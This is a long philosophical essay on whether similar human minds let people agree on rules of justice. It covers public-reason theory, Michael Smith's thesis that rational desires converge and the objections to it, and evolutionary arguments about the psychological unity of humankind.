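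Rawls and Gaus rely more on evidence about actual societies, whose shared ideas and practices make an empty set unlikely. In the discussion of *The Range of Justice*, the economist Peter Boettke observed that communities have very different property rules, but that all such rules must limit access to a resource, hold its users accountable and penalize people who break them. Gaus agreed, and thought that people agree much more deeply that such matters need settling than on how to settle them. If life without any property rule is bad enough for everyone, that is a good reason to expect some property rule to be eligible. The reason is weaker for wages, because people like Ruth may do well enough without a rule. Rawls admitted that a society might have a basic structure that nobody could justify to all its members.

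Gaus also suggests exempting people who object to a rule while keeping it for everyone else. Exemptions work well when excusing an objector has little effect on others, as when a pacifist stays home while the army recruits other people. They work badly for dividing a fixed sum, since Ruth can't opt out of equal shares without changing what Omar and Lena receive. Iverson also warns of balkanization, in which so many groups have exemptions that little common morality remains.

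The easiest way to keep the set from being empty is to restrict who has a veto. Eric Mack imagined a man whose central ambition is to be a superb random killer. If he has a veto, even a rule against unprovoked killing fails, because he has reason to reject it. Gaus would exclude him, along with an environmentalist who would rid the planet of human beings if she could, because neither wants to live with others on terms those others could see reason to accept. He admits that we would then have no moral authority over such people and could only act on our own convictions toward them.

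Leaving out the killer is reasonable, but the argument from similar minds was supposed to show that people are alike enough to agree. If a theory gets agreement by excluding those who would not agree, human similarity matters only insofar as it keeps the number of excluded people small. Gaus thinks the overwhelming majority of people belong in the eligible set. That may well be true, but it is a claim about psychology, and defining the set can't establish it.

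### Compared with what?

Richard Arneson, in *Drawing the Baseline*, objects to judging rules by comparison with having no rule. He sees why Gaus needs some standard of acceptability, since the pickiest people would otherwise have too much influence. But if everyone must consider a political order better than none, one person who considers all government immoral can leave everyone without a government, which many people would regard as horrible. Similarly, some people are horrified by a minimal state that does nothing to secure decent opportunities for the poor, and others by a state that takes property to do so. A theory that treats the minimal state as the default whenever people disagree favors the second group's view without justification.

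Gaus defends the default because he holds that free and equal people owe each other a justification when they claim authority, but not when they merely decline to obey. In Iverson's example, Harrison tells Don that it is wrong to drink while grading exams. Harrison has to give Don a reason Don can accept, and if he can't, Don may drink without justifying it to anyone. This seems right for many private habits, but it is less convincing when the absence of a rule also imposes something on people. If the travellers in the forest have no rule about the pie, whoever grabs it first eats it, and the others go hungry because of a default they never accepted.

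In reply to Arneson, Gaus suggested locating a person's baseline by asking whether her best response, when others follow a rule, would be to adopt it too. If she would do better to go along with the rule only out of prudence, it falls below her baseline. Gaus conceded that this was hardly even a sketch of an answer.

The result also depends on how much a single proposal contains. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Andrew Lister, 2011) discusses redistributive taxes. A citizen may prefer having no such tax, and if the tax is a separate proposal, her objection defeats it. Without changing her opinions, she may also prefer a whole system of property rights that includes the tax to having no property rights at all, and then the system can be eligible, tax included. Lister expects reasonable people to disagree about how to bundle proposals and how to measure coercion, and therefore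 about which laws are eligible. He prefers to apply the requirement to the reasons behind political decisions. Citizens would set aside reasons that not everyone could reasonably accept and decide by weighing the others, so a disagreement about the outcome would no longer leave them without a rule.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. Whether Ruth can reasonably reject equal shares depends on how her objection compares with other people's objections to the alternatives. Having no rule is just one of those alternatives and has no special status. If Omar and Lena would suffer more from separate bargaining than Ruth would lose under equal shares, her preference for bargaining isn't enough to reject equal shares. This test is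 less likely to rule out every option, because the one that faces the weakest serious objection normally survives. But people need to judge which objections are more serious, and Ruth and Omar may disagree about that too. Scanlon, like the commenter, has in mind people who are sincerely looking for principles that others with the same aim could accept.

### Whose agreement is it?

David Enoch's *The disorder of public reason* (2013) criticizes Gaus's use of improved people. Gaus wants to avoid authoritarianism, in which one person imposes his judgement on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Enoch argues that moderate idealization doesn't reduce this threat. One possible reason is that if the real Ruth rejects equal shares, and Omar tells her that a clearer-headed Ruth would accept them, he is still demanding that she follow a rule she rejects. Another critic, Nicholas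 Wolterstorff, calls it disrespectful and patronizing to coerce someone on the basis of such an idealization.

Gaus can answer that the improvements are modest and that Ruth could come to see the reasons for herself. But keeping the improvements modest limits how far idealization can prevent the set from being empty. Without any idealization, a single confused or stubborn person can veto a good rule. Correcting people more leaves fewer such vetoes but makes it harder to regard the result as something they themselves accept.

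Enoch and several other critics also ask whether the requirement of public justification passes its own test, since reasonable people disagree about whether a rule must be acceptable to everyone. If the requirement applies to itself, it seems to fail. If it doesn't, its defenders seem to be giving their own principle special treatment. Some defenders argue that it can pass, and Gaus argues that exempting it wouldn't be arbitrary.

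The commenter's account of justice faces a similar problem. Yancy thinks equal division is fair whatever anyone believes. He is honestly trying to find out what is fair, and he would not concede that his failure to convince Zaire shows that fairness doesn't require equal shares. If "just" meant "acceptable to all who reason well and seek justice", Yancy would be misusing the word, which is hard to believe. A defender might answer that the account describes what justice is, which competent speakers need not know, just as people talked about water for centuries without knowing it was H₂O. That position is coherent, but it makes the account one conception of justice among others. Someone who rejects that conception could grant that no arrangement is acceptable to all who reason well and seek justice without concluding that nothing is just.

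Arneson thinks the problem disappears if people are sufficiently idealized. Fully rational and informed people would see what reasons there are and how much each weighs, so they would not disagree about justice, although they might agree that several doctrines were equally good. Gaus replies that if "rational" means perceiving the reasons correctly, and the reasons are the same for everyone, this agreement follows from the definitions. Such agreement doesn't help people who reason as well as human beings can and still disagree. The philosopher Michael Smith has a related view about the meaning of moral claims. He thinks they presuppose that fully rational people would come to want the same things.

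## Do moral claims need fully rational people to want the same things?

Smith set out this view in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which is about a puzzle in moral psychology. If Lena concludes that it is right to give Omar a larger share, she seems to have formed a belief about a matter of fact, and normally she will also feel some pull to act on it. But according to a theory that goes back to Hume, a belief alone never motivates anyone. People act because they want something and believe that the action will bring it about, and they could have the belief without the desire. So it is hard to see how Lena's conclusion can be a belief and also motivate her.

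Smith's (2023) solution in *The Refined Moral Problem* depends on distinguishing two senses of "reason". *Motivating reasons* are the psychological states that cause an action, and *normative reasons* are the considerations that justify it. He accepts Hume's account of motivating reasons. But he thinks that Lena has a normative reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. So when she concludes that giving Omar more is right, she believes, roughly, that a fully rational Lena would want her to do it. If she is rational, she will then also want to do it. Having the belief without the desire would be a failure of rationality, because her beliefs and desires wouldn't fit together.

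### What a fully rational person would be like

Smith took most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. This is a high standard. Sobel (1999) points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that someone who leaves a building when the fire alarm rings is making good use of her evidence, but if there is no fire, she falls short of full rationality in Smith's sense.

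Correct deliberation includes finding the means to one's ends and vividly imagining the options. Smith added that the person deliberating must not be depressed or otherwise disturbed, and must try to make her desires coherent and unified. She does this by *reflective equilibrium*, which Rawls described as a method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. *Converging on values* (Hubin, 1999) gives an example of how this might lead people to want the same things. Two people each want their own friends to flourish and don't care about strangers. Each looks for a relevant difference between friends and strangers, finds none, and ends up wanting everyone to flourish.

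Smith's account doesn't specify what a fully rational person wants. If he had stipulated that fully rational people want less suffering, their agreement on this would follow trivially. Hubin and Sobel both give him credit for avoiding such a stipulation.

### Why everyone has to converge

Williams thought that what people would want after ideal deliberation depends on what they wanted at the start, so Ruth and Omar might end up with different reasons. Smith gave two arguments against accepting this conclusion.

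One of Smith's arguments is about subject matter, and it resembles Chappell's complaint about Bob and Sally. If Ruth uses "reason" to refer to what an ideal Ruth would want, and Omar uses it to refer to what an ideal Omar would want, they can't contradict each other about reasons. Smith thought it obvious that people can agree or disagree about reasons, and inferred that the concept of a reason presupposes a common answer.

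Smith's other argument is that a consideration loses its authority if it depends on something arbitrary, and Ruth's desires are arbitrary because she might easily have had different ones. Only desires that people would reach from any starting point avoid this problem.

"Any starting point" includes the starting points of beings who don't exist. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) asks us to imagine that everybody in the actual world wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree completely, but they might all have wanted something else, and then the moral facts would have been different. Smith regards this as a form of relativism, so he required convergence among all possible beings whose desires are immune to reasoned criticism. The argument from similar minds tries to establish far less than this, and for Smith the similarity of human minds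 would be another contingent fact.

Smith acknowledges that analyzing a concept doesn't show that anything falls under it. If fully rational beings would not converge on the same desires, then all talk of obligation rests on a false presupposition, and the error theorist is right. "Just" would apply to nothing, like "phlogiston". On the 1994 account, nobody would have a normative reason, moral or otherwise, to do anything. Smith was optimistic, though, and thought it sensible to proceed as if convergence would occur while philosophers looked for an argument to prove it.

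### Agreement about what?

Fully rational people might agree about what reasons each person has without having the same desires. They might all accept, for example, that Ruth has reason to ask for 600 euros and Omar has reason to ask for 800. Sobel observes that a follower of Williams can accept this agreement, since it allows Ruth and Omar to want entirely different things. But Smith's view requires fully rational people to have the same desires.

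Two people can have the same desire in at least two senses. If both want Omar to have the larger slice of a cake, they want the same outcome. If each wants the larger slice for himself, they want incompatible outcomes, but their desires have the same *de se* content (from the Latin for "of oneself"). Sobel takes Smith to mean sameness of *de se* content. That kind of convergence would do little to resolve questions of justice, since two people who each want the last seat on the bus already have the same *de se* desire and are still in conflict.

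Nathan Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, finds a related tension in Smith's book. Two parents each see their own child drowning, and there is only one life preserver. Smith accepts that each parent has a special reason to save his or her own child. He also holds that people have reason to do what is desirable, and that what is desirable doesn't vary from person to person. But the first child's survival can't be both more and less desirable than the second's. Howard suggests that ideal people converge on the value of certain aims. On this view, the aim that a parent would express as "saving my child" is worthy of pursuit without qualification, although only that parent can have it. This may remove the contradiction, but the parents could agree completely about the worth of each other's aims and still need a rule about who gets the life preserver.

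Desires can also be more or less specific. Sobel contrasts wanting to play the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud with wanting to listen to music. He calls the first desire thick and the second thin. Some thin convergence is almost certain, since perhaps all rational people want to avoid mistakes, but it has no moral consequences. Ruth and Omar both want fair pay, but they disagree once they specify what that means. Sobel worries that someone defending convergence could respond to every disagreement by giving a thinner description of what people want.

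Smith had a good answer to the obvious objection that rational people needn't share the same tastes. He treats a person's preferences as part of their circumstances, and everyone can agree about what to do in those circumstances. For example, Smith prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a bar that serves good wine.

This works only for preferences that people would be happy to see change. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he opposes cruelty even if he comes to want it. Sobel concludes that Smith's fully rational agents must agree about which preferences are mere tastes and must also share their ideals, including personal ones. For example, someone might want to dress well even if he stopped caring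 about clothes, without thinking other people irrational or immoral for dressing badly. It is hard to believe that full rationality would end such differences, and justice doesn't seem to require that they end.

### Reasons without convergence

Sobel's main objection is that people have reasons whether or not anyone else would share their desires. He prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and thinks this is enough to give him a reason to choose it. On Smith's account, if the desires of fully rational people failed to converge, Sobel would have no reason to choose chocolate or to avoid pain. Smith could make the weaker claim that each reason requires convergence only on the matter it concerns, so that disagreement about cruelty would not cancel people's reasons to avoid pain. Sobel rejects this version too, but considers it less absurd.

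He also denies that fully rational people must want the same things for reasons to be a common subject. When Ruth and Omar discuss whether Lena has reason to work fewer hours, they can both be talking about what Lena would want after deliberating well. There is a fact about what she would want, just as there is a fact about how red wine affects the body, and either Ruth or Omar may be wrong about it.

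This is convincing for questions about what a particular person has reason to do, but it helps less with justice. When Omar says that it is unjust to pay by the crate, he means to give Ruth and the owner a reason to pay differently, whatever they want. Sobel concedes that an account like Williams's probably can't make sense of reasons that apply to all agents simply because they are rational. So if fully rational people don't all want the same things, we can still have reasons for choosing chocolate, but it is less clear that anything can be just or unjust.

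### Grounds for pessimism

Hubin thinks fully rational people are very unlikely to converge on the same desires. He imagines one person who wants others to flourish and another who wants them to suffer and die, each for its own sake. Even if both lost their false beliefs, learned all the relevant facts and deliberated for as long as they liked, they seem unlikely to come to want the same things. The malicious person needn't be inconsistent or confused about anything.

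Deliberation might even make people disagree more. Suppose one person wants a slightly more progressive income tax than another does. As they learn more and work out their principles, one might come to favor a radically egalitarian society and the other an almost unregulated market.

Hubin's last argument applies even to ordinary people who start with the same desires. Just as many theories can fit the same observations, there may be several equally good ways to make one set of desires coherent. Two people with identical desires could then deliberate perfectly and reach different results, and there might be no fact about what either would want if fully rational. Hubin also doubts that coherence always makes desires more rational. Someone who wants strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines, would have a tidier set of desires if he wanted all berries and no citrus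 fruit, but it is hard to see what mistake he would be correcting.

Hubin allows that actual human beings might converge, because they may start with similar desires or be naturally inclined to seek consensus with the people around them. He calls this a lucky fact about human nature. It can't help Smith, who needs rationality itself to produce the convergence, but the argument from similar minds can rely on luck. If almost nobody is born wanting others to suffer for its own sake, humans may agree on many rules that a malicious alien would reject. The arguments about taxes and coherence are more troubling for the argument from similar minds, since they apply to people who are alike in every way that evolution could plausibly guarantee.

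Because Smith's condition requires unanimity, a single exception defeats it. Gilbert Harman described a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his organization. According to *The Intellectually Modest Criminal*, this man has not overlooked any evidence or argument, and isn't irrational or weak-willed. If he is fully rational and still wants to steal, then on Smith's account nobody has a moral obligation not to steal. Smith replied that such a man is intellectually arrogant, because he sticks to his own opinion when so many others reject it. The paper finds this reply inadequate. An early opponent of slavery might have been just as alone in their opinion, and a criminal could listen to everyone else with an open mind and remain unmoved.

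### Has moral argument brought people together?

Smith based his optimism partly on history. He claimed that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that this is best explained by people converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that they can discover by reasoning. People once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights as stubbornly as they now disagree about other things, and he thought argument had helped end those disputes. He also pointed out that we tend to notice disagreement and overlook agreement, and that some disputes continue only because one side reasons badly.

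Sobel replies that many of the arguments that changed people's minds contained factual and logical mistakes. Many were also addressed to people in no position to object, or to people who already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary and upbringing. Agreement within one culture may just reveal what its members accepted all along. To support his claim about all rational agents, Smith would need cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of good arguments. Much past agreement also depended on religious authority, which Smith himself considered an obstacle to moral reasoning.

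In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan lists other causes of agreement that have little to do with good reasoning. One is the wish to fit in. In an experiment M. A. Sherif published in 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. At first they described its movement very differently, but when they had to describe it in front of a group, their judgments tended to converge. Another cause is material pressure. Medieval Islamic states taxed non-Muslims, who could avoid the tax by converting, and the wealth of Christian Europe gave Scandinavian nobles a motive to become Christians. People may also value agreement for its own sake, just as football teammates need shirts of the same color but don't much care which color.

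The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks causes like these can't explain the overall pattern. Over the last few centuries, people in many countries have turned against slavery, torture and the exclusion of women from voting, and he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated pressures had all pushed in the same direction. Hassan answers that one social mechanism could explain the shared direction. Nietzsche, for instance, thought the weak promoted equality to protect themselves from the strong. If equality serves that purpose, we should expect it to spread into new areas as people find more ways to use it.

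Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such a story defeats Smith's argument. That seems too strong, because Smith appeals to the best explanation, and a rival explanation has to be about as good as his to displace it. But Smith hasn't shown that his explanation is the best, and the philosopher Shaun Nichols complains that there are too many good stories about the origins of morality and too little evidence to choose among them.

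If people gave up their old views because rulers taxed or threatened them, their agreement is little evidence of what they would accept freely. Nichols himself suggests a different explanation, that norms survive better when they suit human emotions. This would undermine Smith's claim about rational beings in general, but it would support the claim that human beings are similar enough to settle on some of the same rules.

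### A theory that can settle for less

David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) offers another way to connect value with what people would want. It says that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. According to Pigden's *Desiring to Desire*, Lewis took valuing something to mean desiring to desire it. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't want it does not value smoking.

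Lewis saw that the definition raises the question of who "we" are. If "we" includes every possible being, the theory faces the same difficulty as Smith's, because for any given thing, some possible being will probably fail to value it. If "we" means human beings, or people sufficiently like the speaker, the malicious alien is irrelevant. Ruth and Omar would be talking about the same thing as long as both belonged to the group.

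A theory of this kind can also allow for partial agreement. Suppose that under ideal conditions 95 people in 100 would value a rule against cheating workers out of their pay. Strictly speaking, the rule would not be a value for the whole group. But people often keep using a word when nothing fits its definition perfectly. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut, and physicists kept using it after they learned to split atoms. People could likewise keep using "just" in an imperfect sense that was good enough for most purposes.

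The drawback of this loose sense is that the other five people have less reason to listen. They can admit that the rule is just in this sense and ask why that should matter to them. A word for what most people would value on reflection is not empty, but Omar usually wants more than that when he tells the owner that something is unjust. The loose sense also can't settle questions on which the group divides evenly.

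The definition also fails Moore's test, because we can sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good. Pigden explains that many philosophers came to doubt the test, partly because a correct analysis of a word may not be obvious to everyone who uses it. He thinks a revised version still works against Lewis's definition.

### Starting again from agency

Thirty years after his book, Smith calls its route to convergence a dead end. His example is two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each works hard to reach reflective equilibrium and considers the other's premises carefully, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon believes in duties based on what people could justify to one another.

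The conclusions people reach by this method are only as good as their premises, so we need to know whose premises are credible. Credible premises are presumably those that lead to the truth about what is desirable, but Smith had defined that truth as whatever ideal reasoners would converge on, and he was trying to show that they would converge. He now says that his earlier charges of groupthink and intellectual arrogance don't help, because he couldn't explain either without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share. He also loses his answer to Harman's criminal as a result.

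His new argument assumes nothing about morality at the start. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite lives off a host, so one parasite can be better than another at being a parasite. An agent has desires and acts on beliefs about how to satisfy them, so agents too can be better or worse as agents.
2. An ideal agent does what he has most reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning that his success doesn't depend on luck. If one theory of reasons makes an ideal agent's success more robust than another theory does, and is no more extravagant in other ways, that counts in its favor.
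3. Suppose that an agent's reasons depend only on a coherent version of whatever he happens to want, as a follower of Hume would say. His success is then fragile. What he wants now may lead him to ruin the health he will need for what he wants at sixty. Other people may also get in his way, unless they happen to want compatible things, or he can dominate them, or they are too far away to affect him.
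4. Suppose instead that every ideal agent wants all agents to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and wants not to interfere with anyone who is doing so, and that an agent who lacks these desires is open to criticism. Suppose also that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. Each one's success is then much more secure. If one of them lost the desire not to interfere, he would still see that he had a reason not to, and could use self-control to act on it.
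5. So the theory in step 4 is better, and all agents who can have normative reasons have reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever else they want.

This gives Smith a more limited convergence than he wanted in 1994. All possible ideal agents share the desires to help and not to interfere, but their other desires may differ. He now accepts that arbitrary preferences provide reasons, so Sobel's preference for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it whether or not anyone else shares that preference, but Smith identifies moral reasons with the ones that everybody has.

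The argument applies to every possible agent capable of reflection, human or not, much as Kant thought that moral obligations bind all rational beings. Smith believes that kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks have motivating reasons, because desires and beliefs about means explain what they do. But he thinks that neither these animals nor human infants have normative reasons, because they can't grasp the idea that someone who fails to act on such a reason deserves criticism. A reflective alien could grasp it, and would have the same basic moral reasons as Ruth and Omar, however strange its desires. If Smith is right about this, humans and aliens don't need similar minds to have obligations toward each other.

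The weakest step in Smith's argument is probably the one from what makes an agent secure to what he ought to want. An agent is safer if others don't interfere with him, but it doesn't follow that he is safer if he doesn't interfere with them. Smith connects the two by applying the same standard to all agents and placing ideal agents in each other's company. A powerful alien could accept that such a world would be very secure, but reply that the actual world is different. Smith would say that the alien's security depends on luck, since it might have been weaker. That is true, but if it had been weaker, it would have needed humans' goodwill for protection rather than its own. Smith claims to have shown only that his conception of an ideal agent is better than the Humean one, and leaves the argument that it is the best for another occasion.

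Even if the argument succeeds and everyone has reason to help, not to interfere, and otherwise to do as they like, the content and weight of these reasons remain vague. For example, the argument doesn't determine whether helping Omar's household matters more than letting Ruth keep what her crates would earn her. Smith thinks philosophers could make some progress by using reflective equilibrium again, with these reasons as the premises. He expects that people would still have to agree on social rules to settle the rest. Humans and aliens could therefore have the same basic reasons and still find it hard to agree on a rule for dividing anything, and then it might matter again how similar their minds were.

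In 1994 Smith thought he was analyzing a concept that all ordinary speakers shared. He now says that everyday moral thinking may be more diverse than he imagined, and claims only that his moral concepts are available to anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world. That claim could answer an error theorist, but it would not show that Ruth, Omar and Lena have the same concept in mind when they call something unjust. Lewis suggested that some features of the world are so basic that our words tend to refer to them. If so, people with somewhat different ideas could still be talking about the same thing. Smith is tempted by this idea but doesn't commit himself to it.

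## How alike are human minds, and why?

Unlike Smith's theory, the argument from similar minds depends on a fact about one species, that human beings have much the same mental equipment. People believed this long before they had a good explanation for it. Adolf Bastian, a German ship's doctor who became the first director of Berlin's ethnological museum in 1873, traveled for about twenty-five years and came to think that every human mind inherits the same stock of "elementary ideas". He thought customs differ so much because geography and history turn these into the "folk ideas" of particular peoples. Anthropologists later called the thesis the psychic unity of mankind. Franz Boas, who worked at the museum as a young man and later founded the American school of anthropology, traced the differences between peoples to their histories rather than to inborn differences of mind. The modern case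 for Bastian's idea depends on Darwin's theory, which Bastian himself rejected because nobody had ever watched one species turn into another.

### Why complicated equipment has to be common

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides tried to reconcile two seemingly conflicting facts. Everyone except identical twins has a unique set of genes, yet nearly everyone has the same organs in the same places. Those organs still vary in their details, as stomachs do in size, shape and acidity. Tooby and Cosmides think the mind follows the same pattern, for a reason related to sexual reproduction.

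A complex adaptation is an evolved trait that needs many genes working together, and its parts depend on one another like the parts of an engine. Changing the color of the radiator hose affects nothing, but fitting a piston from another model stops the engine. Sexual reproduction mixes the parts in every generation, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. If both parents have the same parts, the mixing does no harm. If the father had the genes for one design of a brain mechanism and the mother had the genes for another, their children would get some of each and probably end up with neither design working. So a complex adaptation that needs hundreds or thousands of genes can be inherited reliably only if practically everyone has all of them.

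Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose a mechanism needs six genes, and each gene occurs independently in one person in ten. The chance that someone has all six is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. That person would also be unlikely to pass the mechanism on to a child. If the child is equally likely to take each gene from either parent, and the other parent is an ordinary member of the population, the child gets any particular one of the six with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55. The chance of getting all six is 0.55<sup>6</sup>, about 1 in 36.

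Six is a small number of genes for a complex adaptation. The same calculation with a hundred is much more demanding:

| Share of people who have each gene | People with all 6 | People with all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million | practically nobody |
| 50% | 1.6% | practically nobody |
| 90% | 53% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% |

With a hundred genes, nearly two thirds of people would lack a complete set even if each gene were present in 99% of the population. (This assumes that a single missing gene ruins the mechanism, which is too strict, since real bodies tolerate many small faults.)

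Evolution gets around the problem by adding one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that works only in combination with A is useful to nearly everyone who gets it, so it spreads too. Suppose B gives people who also have A 5% more surviving children. B's average advantage is 5% if everyone has A, but only 0.5% if one person in ten has it, because nine out of ten carriers of B then gain nothing. Once other genes depend on A, they also tend to keep it from changing, because a change that improved A by itself might stop them from working. Yudkowsky mentions that some of the genes that control the development of human embryos have recognizable counterparts in fruit flies.

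Tooby and Cosmides suggest that people differ genetically as much as they do because of parasites. A parasite can go through nearly a million generations in one human lifetime and adapt to its host's particular chemistry, so it helps if the host's children have slightly different proteins. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the other two, but the layout is the same for the people who live in them. The recombination argument doesn't depend on this hypothesis, which only explains why so much harmless variety persists.

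### The exception for men and women

A womb is a complex adaptation that about half of all people lack, but men carry nearly all the genes for building one and pass them on to their daughters. A gene on the Y chromosome starts the development of testes, and its presence or absence determines which parts of the shared genetic program become active. In alligators, the temperature of the egg determines sex instead. Recombination can't scramble the two designs, because everyone carries the instructions for both.

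Yudkowsky treats sex as the only exception to psychological unity. Neither sex can replace the other, because every child has one mother and one father. If males became scarce, the average male would have more children than the average female, and genes for producing sons would spread. He thinks men and women can have different emotions only where selection has pushed the sexes in opposite directions. Otherwise both sexes get the trait, as they do with nipples.

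Tooby and Cosmides are less strict. They accept that one gene might switch people between two personalities, as long as everybody carried the genes for both. They expect this to be rare, because a switch that responds to a person's surroundings is usually more useful. It lets someone be aggressive where others take advantage of the passive, and peaceful where aggression gets people into trouble. A genetic switch sets the personality at conception, regardless of where the person will live.

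### Could several designs coexist?

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that A needn't be nearly universal before B can spread. If a fifth of the population has A, and B does no harm to the rest, B's average advantage is still 1%, which is enough for a gene to become common. This is correct, but B would be a net disadvantage if it reduced the number of surviving children by more than 1.25% in people without A. The objection also gets weaker as the mechanism gets more complicated. Suppose a sixth gene needs five others, each present in a fifth of the population. Only one carrier in 3,125 would benefit, and the average advantage would be about 0.0016%, so small that chance would matter more. Yudkowsky therefore overstates the requirement for a pair of genes, but he is right about mechanisms that need many genes.

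Normally A would spread until everybody had it, so the population would be mixed only for a while. But selection can keep a population mixed permanently if each type does best when it is rare. In a standard model, animals meet in pairs over a prize worth 4 points. Hawks fight for it, and doves retreat from a hawk but share with another dove. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other loses 10 points from injury, so they average −3 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 2 each. If 10% are hawks, a hawk averages 3.3 points and a dove 1.8, so hawks increase. If 70% are hawks, a hawk averages −0.9 and a dove 0.6, so hawks decline. The population settles at 40% hawks, where both types average 1.2.

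The philosopher Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, gives the real example of a small marine crustacean whose males come in three sizes. Large males guard harems of females inside sponges, and small males sneak in past them. Medium-sized males look like females and imitate the female courtship display, so the large males let them in. The three types differ genetically and have equal reproductive success. Buller, following the biologist David Sloan Wilson, says that no such species could exist if the argument from recombination were sound.

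That goes too far, because Tooby and Cosmides discuss hawks and doves themselves and allow for switches. Buller's better point is that a switch may be enough to produce a different design. Men and women count as different designs even though a single gene makes the difference, and there could be other single-gene differences in human minds. But Tooby and Cosmides knew of no physically distinct human types apart from sex and age. The hawk and dove model can't establish that there are different types of people either. The model gives the same result whether 40% of the animals always fight or every animal fights 40% of the time, and in the second case they all have the same mind.

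### Small differences that add up

Tooby and Cosmides expect people to differ by degrees. They imagine that everyone has the same complicated mechanism for aggression, but that genetic noise makes it easier to trigger in some people than in others. How easily it is triggered would then be *heritable*, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the variation among people, but the mechanism itself would not be. The number of legs people have at birth isn't heritable in this sense, because it hardly varies, even though genes build legs. So evidence that a trait is highly heritable is evidence about how people differ, and may not be evidence about the mechanism they share.

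Studies of twins and families attribute 30 to 60% of the variation in personality traits to genetic differences, according to *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025). Growing up in the same household typically doesn't make people's personalities any more alike. Around 2000, psychologists reported finding individual genes for particular traits, but nearly all of those findings were false. Many thousands of genetic variants affect personality, and each has a tiny effect. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (Schwaba and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 611,037 to 1.14 million people, depending on the trait, and identified 1,260 variants. All common variants together explained 4.8 to 9.3% of the variation in each trait. Schwaba and colleagues think that rare variants, genes that work in combination, and imprecise questionnaires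 may account for much of the gap between such figures and the estimates from twins.

For example, if a thousand genetic variants each pushed someone's temper up or down by one point at random, scores could run from −1,000 to 1,000, but about two thirds of people would fall within 32 points of the average. Temper would vary smoothly across the population, with no separate types, and two brothers could still differ noticeably for life.

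The genetic findings fit what Tooby and Cosmides expected, but they are a weaker test than they appear. The standard method adds up the separate effects of individual variants, so it could easily miss genes that matter only in combination, and an alternative complex design would consist of such combinations. Twin studies hint that these combinations exist, because identical twins often resemble each other in personality more than twice as closely as fraternal twins do, which additive effects alone can't explain. But fraternal twins might instead be exaggerating their differences on questionnaires.

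Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought that psychological unity gives us no information about anyone. The reader's example was pity, which everybody may have the capacity for, though the amount people feel ranges from none to a great deal. The reader is right that a common mechanism doesn't tell us the amount. But if we know that someone is human, we can sensibly ask how much pity he feels, whereas an alien might have nothing that corresponds to pity.

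Settings can also change quickly. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) summarizes a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They agree that 50,000 years is too short for humans to evolve new complex adaptations, but argue that minor ones can spread fast and have large effects. Seven or eight thousand years ago, nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene that lets adults digest milk, and about 80% of people there have it now. It took a Russian scientist only forty years to breed foxes that enjoyed human company. Border collies learn a new command after about five repetitions, while basset hounds need 80 to 100 and even then usually get it wrong.

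Breeders select much more ruthlessly than nature usually does, so dogs and foxes show what selection can do but don't show how it affected people. Cochran and Harpending's evidence about human minds is also thinner than their evidence about milk. They point to recent variants of genes that affect the brain, then suggest pressures that might have favored one ability or another. Still, Sotala's summary weakens a common argument against their view. Tooby and Cosmides cite the finding that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups as evidence that human populations aren't different kinds of people. But about 70% of the genetic variation in dogs lies within breeds, and collies and bassets have different temperaments. So the 85% figure doesn't rule out average differences between human groups, though it isn't evidence for them either.

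### What is the common machinery?

The argument from recombination implies that if the mind contains a complex adaptation, nearly everyone has it. We need other evidence to find out which adaptations the mind contains.

Yudkowsky appeals to a list of human universals compiled by the anthropologist Donald Brown. If explorers met an unknown tribe whose members told stories, married, made promises, kept secrets and became sexually jealous, anthropologists would hardly think it worth reporting. He adds that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and to show them with the same facial expressions, although psychologists now dispute how closely the expressions match. Some universals need no special mental machinery. For example, people everywhere carry water in containers because there is no other good way to carry it. Others look universal mainly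 because they are described so broadly. "Marriage" covers arrangements that the people in them would barely recognize as the same thing. Buller makes a similar criticism of the comparison with anatomy. Everyone's brain has two hemispheres and a cortex, but it doesn't follow that the finer structures are alike, and all other primates also have two hands and two eyes.

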